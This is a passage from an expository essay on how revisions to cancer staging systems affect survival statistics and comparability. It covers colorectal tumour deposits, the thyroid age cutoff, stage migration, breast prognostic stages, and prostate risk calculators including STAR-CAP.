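Later research partly vindicated the staging bodies. The meta-analysis that persuaded the British supported N1c's central idea, that tumour deposits matter even when every lymph node is clear. Gao, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Is the prediction of prognosis not improved by the seventh edition*, compared the sixth and seventh editions on 158,483 SEER records and favoured the seventh. Its concordance index, which measures how well a system ranks patients by survival (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.7692.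 But a smaller single-centre study, reported by Sansom for ecancer, found the seventh edition harder to use and no more accurate overall.

The critics were right about the eighth edition's narrower definition, though. *Limited prognostic value of revised tumour deposit definition* (Stoltz, Lundström and Buchwald, 2026) compared 12,887 Swedish patients from the seventh-edition years with 11,079 from the eighth. Deposits predicted death and distant spread about equally well under both definitions. The stricter definition should have reduced the share of patients with deposits, but the share rose from 9.5% to 12.7%, perhaps because pathologists had become more alert to them. The two groups had surgery years apart and treatment changed in between, so the study cannot fully isolate the effect of the definition.

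The ninth edition drops the exclusion. The Royal College of Pathologists' *Union for International Cancer Control TNM 9 classification of colorectal tumours* (2025) tells British pathologists that a deposit may begin in a vessel or nerve, which is close to what Brouwer and colleagues had recommended. According to UICC's *TNM Committee advances 9th edition staging revisions* (2025), a further colorectal revision should follow in 2027.

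While countries used different editions, comparing their survival rates by stage was unreliable. *TNM Staging of Colorectal Cancer Should be Reconsidered*, a Chinese study, reports that America and China used the seventh edition while some European countries stayed with the fifth. A patient with clear nodes and one 2 mm tumor deposit was stage II in Leeds and stage III in Boston. Such patients do worse than others in stage II, so including them made British stage II survival look slightly worse than American, even if matched patients in the two countries lived equally long.

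England also lost some of the consistency it had tried to protect by declining the new editions. *Deriving stage at diagnosis from multiple population-based sources* used the fifth edition for bowel cancer to compare trends over time. It found that the records seldom stated which edition a hospital had used, and that some contained codes that exist only in the seventh, which showed that hospitals had been mixing the two.

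### Evidence or habit

Refusing the sixth edition was reasonable. It offered little evidence for its outline rule, and when researchers tested the rule, it did worse than the old one on both agreement between pathologists and prediction of survival. Those proposing a change should carry the burden of proof, because every change burdens users, even if it turns out to be harmless.

The case against the seventh edition was weaker. Agreement had fallen, but the new category identified small deposits that the 3 mm rule had counted as part of the main tumour. Gao and colleagues' large study compared the seventh edition with the sixth, which the British had never adopted, so it did not show whether they should give up the fifth. The college could have gathered that evidence itself by requiring stages from both editions on every report from 2010, instead of leaving the second optional. It would then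 have had several years of patients staged both ways, with survival data, when it reviewed the question.

The college's main reason for declining the new edition in 2014 was that it would disturb historical data. This was also its least convincing reason, because it applies equally to good and bad revisions. Its objections about evidence and about agreement between pathologists were better because new findings could resolve them. Yet in 2017 the college accepted an edition because of evidence about survival, without comparable evidence that pathologists could agree on the new definition, and four years later Brouwer and colleagues reported poor agreement.

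A country that declines a new edition is asking for evidence if it says what finding would lead it to adopt the edition and when it will look again. Britain was clear about when it would look again but described the finding only loosely. The Dutch refusal looks more like habit, since the reason Marijnen gave in 2014 concerned a change made in the sixth edition, which the seventh had replaced five years earlier. Marijnen's point about the 3 mm rule was still fair, but by then the question was whether the seventh edition's deposits predicted survival better than the fifth edition's nodes.

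## Thyroid cancer: what moving a cutpoint does to the record

British pathologists kept old rules for bowel cancer partly to keep old and new records comparable. Thyroid cancer shows what they were worried about, because the AJCC raised an age cutpoint there from 45 to 55 for patients diagnosed from January 2018.

Suppose a 50-year-old woman has papillary thyroid cancer, the most common type, which has spread to a lymph node at the side of her neck and no further. Her cancer would be stage IV if her doctors diagnosed it in December 2017, but stage I if they diagnosed it a month later.

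### Why age counts

Papillary and follicular cancers, together called differentiated thyroid cancer, kill few patients, and very few young ones. For these cancers, the AJCC has made age part of the stage in a way it has for no others. Under the seventh edition, a patient younger than 45 was stage II if the cancer had spread to distant organs and stage I otherwise, whatever the size of the tumour or the number of lymph nodes involved. For patients 45 or older, doctors combined T, N and M in the usual way, and any stage was possible.

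The AJCC introduced the age cutoff of 45 in 1983. Nixon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *An International Multi-Institutional Validation of Age 55 Years as a Cutoff*, trace it to early groups of patients whose median age was about 45, a convenient place to split them. Other systems of the time used different cutoffs, such as the Lahey Clinic's 41 for men and 51 for women.

By the 2010s, surgeons had noticed that many patients in their late forties and early fifties did very well despite a stage III or IV label. The label frightened these patients and encouraged doctors to remove more tissue and give more radioactive iodine than was probably necessary.

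### Where 55 came from

Surgeons at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York looked for a better age limit by repeatedly splitting a group of 1,807 patients, much as the lung cancer committee did, and settled on 55. Only 28 of those patients had died of thyroid cancer. Nixon and colleagues then tested 55 on 9,484 patients from ten institutions in the United States, Canada, Australia and Brazil. They staged every patient twice, changing only the age limit. Survival here counts only deaths from thyroid cancer.

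| Stage | Patients, limit at 45 | 10-year survival | Patients, limit at 55 | 10-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6,600 | 99.7% | 7,736 | 99.5% |
| II | 741 | 97.3% | 441 | 94.7% |
| III | 1,230 | 96.6% | 707 | 94.1% |
| IV | 913 | 76.3% | 600 | 67.6% |

The change moved 1,165 patients (12.3%) to a lower stage. All were aged 45 to 54, and they made up 55% of that age group. Most moved to stage I: 329 from stage II, 523 from stage III and 284 from stage IV. Their ten-year survival was 98.2%, which supports the view that the old rule had overstaged them. The other 29 had distant metastases and moved from stage IV to stage II, where their survival of 75.5% was far below that of the other patients there. Nixon and colleagues accepted this because the group was tiny and doctors would treat such patients aggressively whatever their stage.

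The new limit also ranked patients slightly better, with a concordance of 0.92 against 0.90, based on 224 deaths and a median follow-up of 5.3 years. Doctors had treated the 1,165 patients as stage II, III or IV, and some of their good survival may be due to that treatment. Restaging can't show how they would have fared with the lighter treatment that a stage I label may lead to.

*Updated American Joint Committee on Cancer/Tumor-Node-Metastasis Staging System* (Tuttle, Haugen and Perrier, 2017) explains that the AJCC's expert committee responded to this evidence by adopting 55 as the age cutoff, and made two other large changes for differentiated cancers. Spread just beyond the thyroid that is visible only under a microscope no longer affects the stage, and affected lymph nodes now put an older patient in stage II instead of III or IV. Tuttle and Perrier had co-written the validation study,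 so, as with bowel cancer in Britain, some of the people who produced the evidence also explained the decision.

### Risk without a step

Adam, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Patient Age and Cancer-Specific Survival*, objected that earlier researchers had assumed a cutpoint existed and had only tried to locate it. They fitted a curve that could bend at any age to data on 31,802 American patients who had surgery for papillary cancer between 1998 and 2012, 331 of whom died of it. The curve came out straight, and two other curve-fitting methods gave the same result.

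Ten-year survival was 99.5% for patients in their forties, 98.1% in their fifties, 94.8% in their sixties, 91.5% in their seventies and 79.2% in their eighties. The logarithm of the death rate rises in a straight line with age, so each extra year multiplies the risk by about the same factor. On an ordinary graph, the death rate looks flat among the young and then seems to turn upwards, which may be why mid-twentieth-century researchers thought they saw a sharp rise between 40 and 50.

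Adam and colleagues also compared four versions of their model on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The model scored 3,108 with an age limit of 45, 3,071 with a limit of 50, 3,039 with a limit of 55, and 2,953 with age in years. Moving the limit from 45 to 55 therefore closed a little under half of the gap in score between the 45 limit and age in years.

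The New York hospital that proposed a cutoff of 55 produced similar evidence against it. In *Survival from Differentiated Thyroid Cancer*, Ganly, Nixon and colleagues studied 3,664 of its patients and tested age cutoffs every five years from 30 to 70. Every cutoff separated groups with significantly different survival, and none stood out. The risk of death was 37 times higher in patients over 70 than in those under 40. Their scoring chart, which used age in years, had a concordance of 0.96 on the hospital's own patients but only 0.73 on 4,551 patients from elsewhere. The chart was based on 59 deaths, so much of its apparent accuracy was probably specific to that hospital.

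A smooth rise would also explain why studies keep finding different best cutoff ages. *Optimal cut-off age in the TNM Staging system of differentiated thyroid cancer* (2017), a Korean study, found 55.4. Nixon and colleagues cite 57 from *Optimal Cutoff Age for Predicting Mortality Associated with Differentiated Thyroid Cancer*, which covered 35,323 patients, and 60 from about 1,000 Japanese patients. As recently as November 2025, *Optimal cut-off age for AJCC staging system*, by Parvathareddy, Siraj and colleagues, tested limits from 20 to 85 on 1,721 patients in the Middle East.

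The advocates of 55 dispute little of this. Nixon and colleagues write that no single age will be perfect and that systems using continuous variables would probably do better, but that the AJCC's scheme is simple and doctors everywhere already use it. Tuttle and colleagues accept that mortality climbs from about 35. Jatin Shah, senior author of the validation study, and Julie Ann Sosa, senior author of the paper with Adam, both helped write the eighth edition's thyroid chapter. The committee was choosing how many patients to call low risk, and 55 was a better choice than 45 for that purpose, although nothing happens to the disease at either age. The statistical drawbacks of cutting a continuous measure into categories come up again with breast and prostate cancer.

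### How two averages can rise when nobody gets better

Moving a boundary also changes the survival figures for the groups on both sides of it. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) named this effect in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, after a joke credited to the humorist Will Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

Feinstein and colleagues compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with those treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the newer group, both overall and within each of the three main TNM stages. This looked like progress in treatment, but the newer patients had also had many scans that did not exist in the 1950s. The scans revealed small metastases that caused no symptoms, and doctors moved those patients from an earlier stage to a later one. Feinstein and colleagues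 called this stage migration.

In a small example, eight patients have the chances of survival below, in per cent, and a new scan moves the patient with a 60% chance from group A to group B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90, 90, 90, 60 (mean 82.5) | 90, 90, 90 (mean 90) |
| Group B | 40, 40, 20, 20 (mean 30) | 60, 40, 40, 20, 20 (mean 36) |
| All eight | mean 56.25 | mean 56.25 |

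Both groups' averages rise, though no patient's chances have changed. This happens whenever the patient who moves has a worse chance than the average of the group they leave and a better chance than the average of the group they join. Here, the patient's 60 lies between the two averages, 30 and 82.5.

The mean for all eight patients stays the same, which suggests checking for stage migration by comparing survival in whole cohorts. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a 2026 paper on lymph node examination in lung cancer surgery, points out that stage migration distorts survival within stages but not in the whole cohort. This check is limited because whole-cohort survival can differ for other reasons. Feinstein and colleagues found higher survival in their whole newer group too, because doctors had caught those patients at a more favourable point in the disease and the count of months began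 earlier. When they sorted both groups by symptoms, which scans cannot change, survival was similar.

### The same arithmetic in reverse

The thyroid revision moved patients from worse stages to better ones, so average survival fell in every stage. The 284 patients who moved from stage IV to stage I had a ten-year survival of 94.8%. That was above the stage IV average of 76.3% and below the stage I average of 99.7%, so their move lowered both. Survival across all 9,484 patients was 96.9% under either cutpoint.

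Someone comparing published figures from before and after the change could easily and wrongly conclude that treatment had got worse, because stage IV survival drops by almost nine percentage points. They could also wrongly conclude that doctors were finding the disease earlier, because the share of patients in stages III and IV drops from 22.6% to 13.8%. The full eighth edition shifts the figures further than the age limit alone. Tuttle and colleagues expected ten-year survival of 60–70% in the new stage III, compared with 88–95% in the old one. *Using The Cancer Genome Atlas data to refine the 8th edition* reports that stages III and IV now hold less than 5% of patients, and that the downstaging was deliberate. It also reports that a non-negligible number of the downstaged patients died, and that many researchers have asked whether the edition can be made safer for them.

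### What trends over time can show

Trovato and colleagues looked for signs of revisions in a different record, the number of new thyroid cancers registered in the United States each year from 1975 to 2023. Papillary cancer rose from 3.6 to 12.8 cases per 100,000 people, while follicular cancer rose only from 0.7 to 1.2. They scanned the yearly rates for points where two separate trend lines fitted much better than one. For papillary cancer they found four, in 1987, 1997, 2004 and 2014, and each coincided with a new edition of a staging manual or pathology handbook. The largest jump came in 2004, when the World Health Organization standardised how pathologists report papillary cancers smaller than a centimetre.

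The coincidences make it plausible that revised definitions drove part of the rise, but they can't establish it, as Trovato and colleagues acknowledge. They had no comparison population and no measure of whether pathologists followed the new criteria. Ultrasound and needle biopsy were also spreading in the same decades and finding small tumours that would once have gone unnoticed. The dates also match a little too closely, since pathologists need time to adopt a new handbook, and the paper even attributes the 1987 break partly to criteria published in 1988.

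The study found no significant change in level or slope in 2016 or 2017, when the eighth editions appeared. The new age limit would not be expected to cause one, because a patient who moves from stage IV to stage I still counts as one new case. To measure a revision's effect, researchers have to apply both the old and new rules to the same patients.

### Restaging old patients and staging new ones twice

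Researchers can reclassify old cases under the new rules, as Nixon and colleagues did, if the records are detailed enough. For thyroid cancer, an old record must include the following:

| Change in the eighth edition | What the old record must contain |
|---|---|
| Age limit moves from 45 to 55 | Age in years at diagnosis, not "45 or over" |
| Microscopic spread beyond the thyroid no longer counts | Tumour size, and whether any spread was visible to the surgeon or on scans |
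| Affected nodes make an older patient stage II | Whether any nodes were affected, not just the stage group |

The second change causes the most trouble because the old T3 code covers tumours that now belong to different stages. A 60-year-old recorded only as T3 N0 M0 is now stage II if the tumour was larger than 4 cm, but stage I if it was 2 cm and its spread through the thyroid's capsule was visible only under a microscope.

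Researchers can sometimes recover a detail missing from the record by going back to stored material. In Urology Times' *decade long gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, the urologist Albertsen describes having three pathologists reread slides from 1,858 men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1990 and 1992, without seeing the original readings. Albertsen advised anyone using historical patients for comparison to reread the slides "because the yardstick has changed." If no scan was taken in 1955, however, there is nothing to reread, and researchers have to sort the new patients using only what doctors knew about the old ones, as Feinstein and colleagues did with symptoms.

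The other remedy is double reporting, in which doctors or registries stage the same new cases under the old and new rules for a time. This takes extra work, and each stage must be labelled with its edition, but the details are fresh and nobody has to guess. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* reports that 11.9% of patients in one British cancer network changed stage when classified under the seventh edition instead of the sixth. Reclassification alone shifted survival in stages I and II, while stages III and IV were unaffected. The comparison also tested the revision itself, showing that the seventh edition predicted survival better.

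Double reporting yields a conversion table, which can help registries that kept only totals. In Nixon and colleagues' data, 43% of old stage III patients became stage I when the age limit moved. But the percentages depend on the patient population. In the Korean study, the same change moved about 20% of patients down to stage I, compared with 12% in the international group. A registry that used the international table for Korean patients would have underestimated the shift by about 40%, so each registry needs to stage at least a sample of its own cases both ways.

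## Breast and prostate cancer: more categories or a continuous score

The thyroid dispute was about where to set the cutoff for age, the only non-anatomical measure involved. By the 2010s, doctors treating breast and prostate cancer had several non-anatomical measures that helped predict survival. For breast cancer, the AJCC's eighth edition built these measures into the stage, so many more combinations of measurements led to the same few stage groups. For prostate cancer, it kept a short table of stage groups and added two statistical models that estimate an individual patient's chance of survival.

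### Breast cancer: tumour biology enters the stage

Breast cancer staging added four measures to tumour size, lymph nodes and metastases. Grade, from 1 to 3, rates how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope. The oestrogen receptor (ER) and progesterone receptor (PR) are proteins through which hormones make a tumour grow, and tumours that have them usually respond to hormone-blocking drugs. HER2 is a growth protein that drugs such as trastuzumab target. Doctors had used these results to choose treatment for years, but the stage had not included them.

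*Breast Cancer Staging 8th Edition of the AJCC Staging Manual*, by Winchester, gives the teaching case of a 56-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm lump and cancer in nearby armpit nodes (T2 N1 M0). On anatomy alone she is stage IIB. The new table puts her in stage IIIB because her tumour is grade 3 and negative for ER, PR and HER2. Without those receptors, neither hormone-blocking drugs nor trastuzumab will help her.

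Winchester also counts 4,224 possible combinations, from 16 T categories, 11 N categories, one M category (no distant spread), three grades and two possible results for each of ER, PR and HER2. The AJCC's breast panel had about 305,000 patients for this analysis, an average of 72 per combination, and rare combinations would have had almost none. The panel therefore first collapsed the anatomy into five groupings, which left 120 combinations with an average of about 2,500 patients each. The tables can't show whether a high grade matters more for a small tumour with affected nodes than for a larger one without them, because both start from the same anatomic group.

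This approach could not be extended to women who have chemotherapy before surgery. Their outlook also depends on how much the tumour shrank, which hospitals do not record in a standard way, and Winchester counts 720 combinations for only 44,000 patients. In the teaching case, chemotherapy cleared the cancer from the woman's lymph nodes and left only spots of 3 mm or less in the breast. After surgery she gets new T and N categories but no new stage group.

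The AJCC kept the purely anatomic stage beside the new "prognostic" one. *New and Important Changes in the TNM Staging System for Breast Cancer* (Hortobagyi, Edge and Giuliano, 2018) attributes this to the need for continuity with older records and to regions where hospitals cannot always test for receptors. American doctors and registries are not allowed to use the anatomic table. *Breast AJCC 8th Edition Staging* (Gress, 2023) tells registry staff that this applies even when a missing result leaves the stage unknown, because mixing the two systems would skew the data. The rule is strict but sensible, since the label IIB describes different groups of patients in the two systems.

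Old records are harder to convert than new ones. Registries still collect T, N and M, so a researcher can work out the anatomic stage of a woman diagnosed in 2020, but not the prognostic stage of a woman diagnosed in 1990 if her hospital never tested for HER2.

### A correction before the rules took effect

The AJCC originally planned for the eighth edition to take effect in January 2017. Paxton (2016) reported that two US federal agencies that run cancer registries tested whether their systems could record the new breast stage and found that the systems lacked the necessary data fields. In the same test, more than 40% of patients with stage I–III breast cancer changed stage, about half of them up and half down. The AJCC delayed the start by a year.

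The AJCC used the extra year to check the breast chapter against another year of patients. On 13 November 2017, seven weeks before the new start date, it replaced the single prognostic table with two (AJCC, 2017). Doctors use the clinical table for every patient before treatment, and the pathological table for those who have surgery first. Owners of the manual had to download a new chapter.

*Clinical Effects of First and Last Updates of 8th Edition* (İbiş, 2018) shows how much the correction mattered. İbiş staged 353 women who had surgery in Istanbul between 2004 and 2006 by anatomy, by the 2016 table and by the 2017 pathological table.

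| Compared with anatomic stage | 2016 table | 2017 table |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 135 (38.2%) | 22 (6.2%) |
| Same | 100 (28.3%) | 161 (45.6%) |
| Lower | 68 (19.3%) | 170 (48.2%) |
| No stage available | 50 (14.2%) | 0 |

The 2016 table mostly moved these women to higher stages, and it had no stage for one in seven of them, although their T, N, grade and receptor results were all recorded. The 2017 table mostly moved them to lower stages. If the AJCC had kept its original start date, American registries would have spent most of 2017 recording stages from the 2016 table before the committee withdrew it.

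Both versions were based on large datasets with short follow-up. İbiş reports about 238,000 patients for the first version, and 334,000 and 306,000 for the two later tables, all from a US hospital database. Median follow-up for the later tables was about three and a half years, but hormone-sensitive breast cancers often return after five years or more. The data may therefore underestimate the risk from the same tumours that the new tables move to lower stages.

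### Discrimination and calibration

A prediction can be good in two separate ways. One is discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. To compute the concordance index, researchers take every pair of patients in which one is known to have died before the other. They count one point if the prediction gave the first to die a higher risk, half a point if it gave both the same risk, and nothing if it gave the first to die a lower risk. The index is the average over all these pairs. Two patients in the same stage always tie, which is one reason a system with few groups scores lower than a system with many.

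Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated calculator gives 1,000 patients each a 17% chance of dying, about 170 of them will die. Doubling every probability in a well-made calculator would make the probabilities badly wrong but leave the ranking of patients, and so the concordance index, unchanged.

A stage group such as "stage II" is not a probability, so calibration applies only once a doctor attaches a survival figure to it. That figure goes out of date when treatment improves.

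### Did the new breast stages predict better?

They did, by a modest amount. *Summary of details of studies*, a supplement to a later paper, lists 16 attempts to test the prognostic stage. The share of patients who changed stage ranged from 37% in a group of 493,854 Americans to 74% in a group with locally advanced cancer. The direction also varied, with a Montreal hospital moving 39% of its patients up and 8% down, and a Singapore group moving 6% up and 41% down. The 2017 switch of tables may explain part of this, given what happened in Istanbul.

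Five of the 16 studies used American databases from years that overlap with the panel's own data, so they are weak independent tests. In one of the five, with 209,304 patients, the concordance index rose from 0.767 for anatomic stage to 0.814 for prognostic stage, one of the largest gains.

Gains outside the United States look smaller. Song, van Gils and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory Ability and Clinical Utility of the AJCC7 and AJCC8 Staging Systems*, staged 4,151 Malaysian women under both systems. The new system moved 36% of them to a lower stage and 7% to a higher one, and concordance for overall survival rose from 0.720 to 0.745. But when the researchers added age, type of surgery, drug treatment and a few other factors to both models, the old system did as well as the new one (0.799 against 0.795). This is probably because treatment provides much of the same information. For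 example, a woman on hormone-blocking drugs almost certainly has a hormone-sensitive tumour.

The new stage was still useful for some women. Song and colleagues found that 95% of the 150 patients who moved from IIIA to IB were alive after five years, compared with 88% expected for stage IIIA. But 192 women (4.6%) had no prognostic stage because a result was missing, most often the tumour's grade or its HER2 status. Both hospitals are in a fairly affluent part of the country, and Song and colleagues expect more missing data elsewhere, noting that about 50% of records in India and 70% in Zimbabwe lacked even the anatomic stage. They recommend that poorer health systems keep the anatomic scheme.

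That advice is sound, though the statistics behind it are weaker than they look. Song and colleagues treated the two systems as comparable because their confidence intervals overlapped, but both figures come from the same women, so an interval for the difference would have been a sharper test. The study also measured only discrimination, or how well each system ranks patients by risk. Winchester notes that the tables assume patients are treated according to guidelines, and only 6.6% of the Malaysian women received targeted drugs. A HER2-positive patient who never gets trastuzumab could be ranked correctly against other patients and still have a much worse chance of survival than the American figures for her stage suggest.

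The gain is also uneven across types of cancer. *AJCC 8th edition prognostic staging provides no better discriminatory ability in prognosis* (He, Tsang and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement for triple-negative cancers, which lack all three receptors. Most of the added measures are identical in these patients, so grade is the only one that can distinguish them.

### Prostate cancer: stage groups with calculators beside them

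Besides anatomy, prostate stages already used the Gleason score, a pathologist's grading of the tumour's appearance, and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases. Buyyounouski, Choyke and colleagues (2017) summarise the eighth edition's changes in *Prostate cancer*. The committee simplified the T2 category for surgically removed tumours, added a five-step version of the Gleason grading called grade groups, and moved some cancers still confined to the prostate into stage III because of their PSA or grade. It also included two statistical prediction models in the chapter.

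In *The AJCC Gets Personal* (2016), Compton, who led the AJCC group in charge of this work, distinguishes a classifier, which sorts patients into ordered bins, from a calculator, which combines many factors into a probability for one person. A classifier can use only as many factors as people can manage, a limit calculators don't have, and patients in the same bin still differ. In Compton's example, a classifier shows that 20% of patients with stage II disease die of it, while a calculator gives a particular patient a 17% chance of dying of it.

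The AJCC wanted both categories and a continuous score because they serve different purposes. Registries and trials need the categories. According to Saoud, Abou Heidar and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Prognostic Biomarkers into Risk Assessment Models and TNM Staging*, the two models cover only metastatic prostate cancer that keeps growing despite hormone treatment, and they use measures such as PSA, haemoglobin and how well the patient can manage daily life. Stage is of little help for these men, because some were stage IV from the start and the others still have the stage assigned at diagnosis, which may be years old.

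The AJCC did not simply pick two popular calculators. Its experts met in Phoenix for two days in January 2015 and wrote 16 rules, which *American Joint Committee on Cancer acceptance criteria for inclusion of risk models* (Kattan and colleagues, 2016) set out. A calculator has to pass all of them. In Compton's summary, the 13 requirements are that the developers:

1. predict overall survival or death from the cancer in question;
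2. address a question that matters in the clinic;
3. include the relevant predictors, or justify leaving one out;
4. describe the patients and the rules for including them;
5. validate the model on outside patients, or by the best internal methods;
6. define "time zero", the moment from which the prediction runs;
7. use only predictors that doctors know at time zero, and define them well enough for others to use;
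8. give enough detail for someone else to run the model;
9. report a measure of discrimination;
10. check calibration within bands of predicted risk, not only on average;
11. use patients and hospitals that resemble today's;
12. state what initial treatment patients had, and when;
13. publish the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

The AJCC also rejects a model if many patients had almost no follow-up, if the developers do not say how many values were missing from the validation data, or if those data contain few deaths.

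Most candidates failed, by Compton's count.

| Cancer | Calculators judged | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 37 | 2 |
| Breast | 27 | 2 |
| Lung | 27 | 0 |
| Prostate | 16 | 2 |
| Melanoma | 7 | 0 |
| Head and neck | 4 | 4 |
| Soft tissue sarcoma | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 122 | 11 |

Saoud and colleagues report that the AJCC accepted no model for men whose prostate cancer has not spread, because it required models to use survival as the endpoint and to have widely applicable results. Such cancers grow slowly, and many tools instead predict a rise in PSA after surgery, which researchers can observe within a few years.

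The AJCC set a stricter standard for calculators than for its own stage tables. The first breast table would have failed requirement 8 because it gave no stage to some patients with complete results. The panel's short follow-up would at least have raised questions.

### What a cutpoint loses

Suppose two men have small prostate cancers that a doctor can't feel (T1c), both in the lowest grade group, with no spread. One has a PSA of 9.9 and the other 10.1. The eighth edition puts the first in stage I and the second in stage IIA, because the cutpoint is 10. A third man, otherwise identical, has a PSA of 19.9 and is also in stage IIA.

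If risk rose in proportion to PSA, which is a simplification, the second man's risk would be 2% higher than the first's, and the third man's would be 97% higher than the second's. Yet the second man is in a different stage from the first and the same stage as the third. The first two men might also swap stages if they were retested next week, because PSA commonly varies by more than 0.2 between tests.

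If a marker follows a bell curve and has a linear effect on the outcome, we can calculate how much information is lost by using cutpoints. We sort patients by marker value into equal-sized groups and replace each patient's value with the group's average. The squared correlation between the old and new values is the share of the marker's information that remains.

| Equal groups | Information kept |
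|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 9 | 95% |

Splitting patients at the median reduces a study's statistical power as much as discarding about a third of them. Uneven splits lose more power, and a cutpoint that puts a tenth of the patients on one side is equivalent to keeping only 34% of them. The loss shrinks quickly as groups are added, and with nine groups it is small.

Data from real patients support this. In the thyroid study by Adam and colleagues, age in years fitted deaths much better than any single age limit did. In *A Patient-Centered Methodology That Improves the Accuracy of Prognostic Predictions in Cancer* (2013), Kashani-Sabet, Sagebiel and colleagues gave each of 1,222 melanoma patients an individual probability of dying within five years. On a scale similar to the concordance index, these probabilities scored 0.867 at separating patients who died from those who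 survived, compared with 0.787 for AJCC stage. That gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by grouping patients, because the individual probabilities also used more facts about each patient.

### STAR-CAP: points first, then groups

A later staging system for prostate cancer falls between the two approaches. STAR-CAP, the International Staging Collaboration for Cancer of the Prostate, pooled the records of 19,684 men from 55 sites in the United States, Canada and Europe. All had cancer without distant spread and underwent surgery or radiotherapy between 1992 and 2013. *Development and Validation of a Clinical Prognostic Stage Group System* (Dess and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting system.

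The team randomly divided the men into a set for building the model and a set for testing it, and its statisticians could not see the test set until they had finalized the model. They used a regression that allows for deaths from other causes, which matters in a disease of older men. Each patient gets points for age, T category, N category, Gleason grade, PSA and the percentage of biopsy samples that contain cancer. The total places him in one of nine groups, from IA to IIIC. In the test set, the predicted chance of dying from prostate cancer within ten years ranged from 0.3% in the lowest group to 40.0% in the highest.

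The nine STAR-CAP groups had a concordance index of 0.796, against 0.757 for the AJCC's eighth-edition groups. Two other groupings in common use, with three and four tiers, scored 0.729 and 0.746, against 0.794 for STAR-CAP. These comparisons mix two effects, because STAR-CAP both has more groups and uses more information. Dess and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by building individualised models, which give each man his own risk. The nine groups did about as well as these models, which fits the arithmetic above.

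STAR-CAP still uses cutpoints. It sorts PSA into bands, one of which ends at 10, so the men with 9.9 and 10.1 get different points. But PSA points are now only part of a total score, so the second man moves into a higher group only if his other results already put him close to the boundary.

The ASCO Post's *Development of a Clinical Prognostic Stage Group System for Nonmetastatic Prostate Cancer* quotes the team's statement that STAR-CAP meets the AJCC's criteria. Michael Kattan, lead author of those criteria, is also a co-author of STAR-CAP and of the AJCC's paper on the prostate chapter. The blinded test set gives some protection against a biased assessment. But every man in the data had treatment meant to cure him, so the figures may not apply to men who choose monitoring instead, and only 22 men in the set used to build the model had cancer in their lymph nodes.

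### The case for categories

Four stages are easy to remember, and a surgeon, a registrar and a patient can all use the same word for them. The breast tables have partly lost this advantage, because nobody can memorise 120 combinations and doctors now look up the stage in a table or an app. The prognostic stage needs nearly as many inputs as a calculator but still gives a coarse answer.

Categories can also cope with missing data if they need few inputs. Most doctors can assign a patient's T, N and M categories from an examination and a scan, but a score needs every input. *Performance of a Prostate-Specific Membrane Antigen Positron Emission Tomography/Computed Tomography–Derived Risk-Stratification Tool* compared several prostate risk tools and had to drop 3,730 patients, 16% of its national registry sample, because their records lacked details that some of the tools required. The breast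 stage has the same weakness, as the Malaysian figures show, so the advantage comes more from relying on simple anatomy than from using categories.

Clinical trials need an entry rule that stays the same for years and means the same thing in every hospital. Prostate cancer suggests that stage groups can fail to meet this need too. Demsky points out in *Toward a New Staging System for Prostate Cancer, and Why it Matters* that national treatment guidelines and trials of new medicines have never adopted the numbered stages for the disease. Doctors have used other risk groups, which they evidently found more useful.

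The best argument for categories is that treatment is a yes-or-no decision. A patient either has chemotherapy or does not, so someone has to set a cutoff.

### The case for scores

Doctors need cutpoints to make decisions, but where a cutpoint belongs depends on the decision. The level of risk that justifies starting chemotherapy differs from the level that justifies another scan. A score lets doctors set a separate cutpoint for each decision, while a stage fixes the same few boundaries for all of them.

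Oncotype DX, a test of 21 genes in breast tumours, works this way. It gives a recurrence score, which a large trial called TAILORx used to assign treatment. Women scoring below 11 received hormone treatment alone, those scoring 26 or above also received chemotherapy, and those in the uncertain range from 11 to 25 were randomly assigned to one or the other. The AJCC then added part of this to its staging, placing women with small tumours, clear nodes, the required receptor status and a score below 11 in stage IA. İbiş found that the addition makes little difference under the corrected tables, since 83 of the 97 Istanbul women who qualified for the test would be IA even with a high score. Two women in stage IA could need different treatment, and only the score would distinguish them.

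New facts are also easier to add to a score. Another yes-or-no marker would double the breast table from 120 combinations to 240 but add only one term to a formula.

Calculators also have limits. Compton mentions patients with stage II colon cancer, 80% of whom surgery cures, who want to know whether they are in the 80%. A calculator can't tell them that either. It can only give them a more individual estimate, and one such as 83% looks more exact than the data behind it. Estimates also become outdated as treatment improves, so calculators need continual recalibration. Kattan expected reliance on anatomic staging to decline as calculators improved, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Better prognostic models would aid precision treatment*. Only 11 of 122 calculators had passed, so they still needed much improvement.

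### A score beneath published groups

Several prostate cancer teams compute a continuous score and publish risk groups cut from it, much as an AI developer might track a capability index and attach safeguards to set values. *External validation of a prognostic model of overall survival* (2023) tested a model on new patients with advanced, hormone-resistant disease, then used it to define sets of two and three risk groups. The scan-based tool mentioned above divides predicted risk into four groups, with cutpoints at 14%, 27% and 41%.

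Dividing a continuous score into groups keeps most of what each side wants, provided there are enough groups and hospitals store the score and its inputs as well as the group. Nine groups seem to be plenty, while three lose a good deal of information. Storing the underlying data, as with tumour sizes in lung cancer, lets a committee that moves a cutpoint regroup old patients and avoid the stage migration seen in thyroid cancer. Changing the formula is more awkward because it alters every patient's score, so the formula needs a version number, as a staging edition does.

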